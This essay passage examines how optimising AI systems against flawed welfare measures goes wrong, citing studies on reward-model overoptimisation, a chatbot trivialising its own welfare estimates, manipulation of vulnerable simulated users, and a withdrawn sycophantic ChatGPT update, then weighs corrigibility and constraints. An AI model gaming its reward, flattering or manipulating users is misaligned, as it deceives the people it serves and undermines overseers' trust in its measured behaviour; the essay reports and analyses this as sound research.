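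In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of a system for allocating heart transplants. About 40 comparisons per person were enough to estimate how much each person cared about each of six goals. On average, participants gave 37 per cent of the weight to years of life gained, 28 per cent to survival on the waiting list, and 19 per cent in total to transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups.

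In a simulation with American data from 2019, a policy trained on these weights achieved 95 per cent of the best score possible with hindsight, while current rules achieved 66 per cent. But giving each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years achieved 92 per cent, so most of the improvement came from one goal that the respondents favoured. The weights cover a short list of goods, mainly health, and average the views of people who disagreed considerably. Patients who are biologically hard to match might well give their own group's transplant rate more weight than the 10 per cent it received.

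### What strong optimisation does to a flawed measure

Goodhart's law applies to any target, but the damage grows with the power of whoever pursues it. Suppose that a policy's measured score is its true value plus an error, that both follow bell curves with the same spread, and that someone picks the highest-scoring of many policies. The table shows what they can expect, in standard deviations of true value.

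| Policies compared | Measured score of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A wider search still finds better policies here, but the measure overstates their value by more and more. If a few of the errors are enormous, a wide search mostly finds the policies with those errors. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested this with reward models. They treated one reward model as the true aim and trained another to imitate it. As they optimised harder for the imitation's scores, the true score rose at first and then fell.

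Goods that the measure omits are especially at risk. Suppose a system's score counts only income, and it can raise A's income by using up A's free time. A weak optimiser might find A a better-paid job with the same hours, but a strong one can score higher by also filling A's free time with paid work until more work would no longer raise A's income.

Optimisers have found gaps of this kind in recent experiments. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to maximise the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's. Half of "user welfare" was answer quality, and the rest was brevity and speed. The model's reasoning had to include estimates of how each possible reply would affect the two sides. In some cases it gave both sides identical payoffs for every reply, which made the welfare calculation trivial, so the researchers added a rule against it.

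Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for rules that would raise a "stability" score in a simulated society of six AI agents. The score gave 50 per cent weight to productivity and 30 per cent to survival, and subtracted up to 20 per cent for conflict. The best rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.249 for "be helpful, harmless and honest". All of the gain came from productivity. Survival stayed at 33 per cent because the game eliminated four of the six agents whatever they did. Social actions such as messages fell from 62 per cent of all actions to under 1 per cent. That is efficient if talking is only a means of coordination, but a human society run this way would lose most of its conversation with no effect on the score.

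A system that deals with people can also change the answers they give. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, of whom only 2 per cent were open to manipulation. The chatbots learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the others normally. A system trained to maximise life satisfaction could similarly teach people to expect less, which would raise their scores without improving their lives.

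The system could also change who answers. If the unhappiest users give up on a product, the average rating rises, just as measured mean income did when A dropped out of the survey. A system able to create digital minds could add respondents who were easy to satisfy.

### Whether to maximise at all

One response is to choose a better function. In *Position*, Ashton Anderson and colleagues propose that AI companies offer an optional mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing, measured by, for example, less regret and progress towards their goals. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them, and could always overrule it. Harm to other people would be a constraint. The main obstacle is that training tends to follow ratings, because they arrive every minute while regret may take months to appear. An optional mode also does nothing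 for F, who never uses the product but is affected by it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that AI systems remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Suppose a planning system thinks the government's ε is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Growth has an equally distributed equivalent of 41.0 thousand if ε is 0.5 and 23.8 thousand if it is 2, while Transfer has 35.6 thousand and 30.0 thousand. If the system must choose without knowing ε, Transfer is slightly better, at 32.8 thousand on average. If it can ask the government first and then choose the better policy, it can expect 35.5 thousand, a gain of 2.7 thousand a person. This assumes that a thousand counts the same under both values of ε.

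This gives a system a reason to accept correction, but the reason disappears once the system becomes certain, and it may become certain of something false. For example, a system that considers only different values of ε will never learn that some voters oppose Transfer because they think E earned the money.

Others would restrict what a system may do in pursuit of any goal. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users request them. Such limits do not depend on getting the welfare function right, but they leave much undecided, since Growth and Transfer could both be legal. A strong optimiser will also go right up to a limit. If nobody may have less than 15 thousand, and giving money to others raises the score more, A will get exactly 15 thousand.

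Public deliberation could settle where to put such limits and how much weight A's gains should have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The process is easier to defend than relying on a few engineers' opinions, but the organisers still decided whom to invite. Foreigners had no vote, and future people and animals cannot take part in any such exercise. Deliberation is also too slow for each decision a system makes, so it works best for rules that apply to many decisions.

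The leading developers' published principles mix these approaches, and the two best-known documents set no welfare function. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks them to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic, and to give weight to people outside the conversation. It treats ethics as a subject still under investigation and includes a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, asks models to interpret its rules in light of the company's aim of benefiting humanity, but forbids them to act directly on that aim unless instructed. Under that rule, a model may calculate how Growth and Transfer compare for any ε a minister names, but it may not try to bring about the higher-ranked policy on its own initiative.
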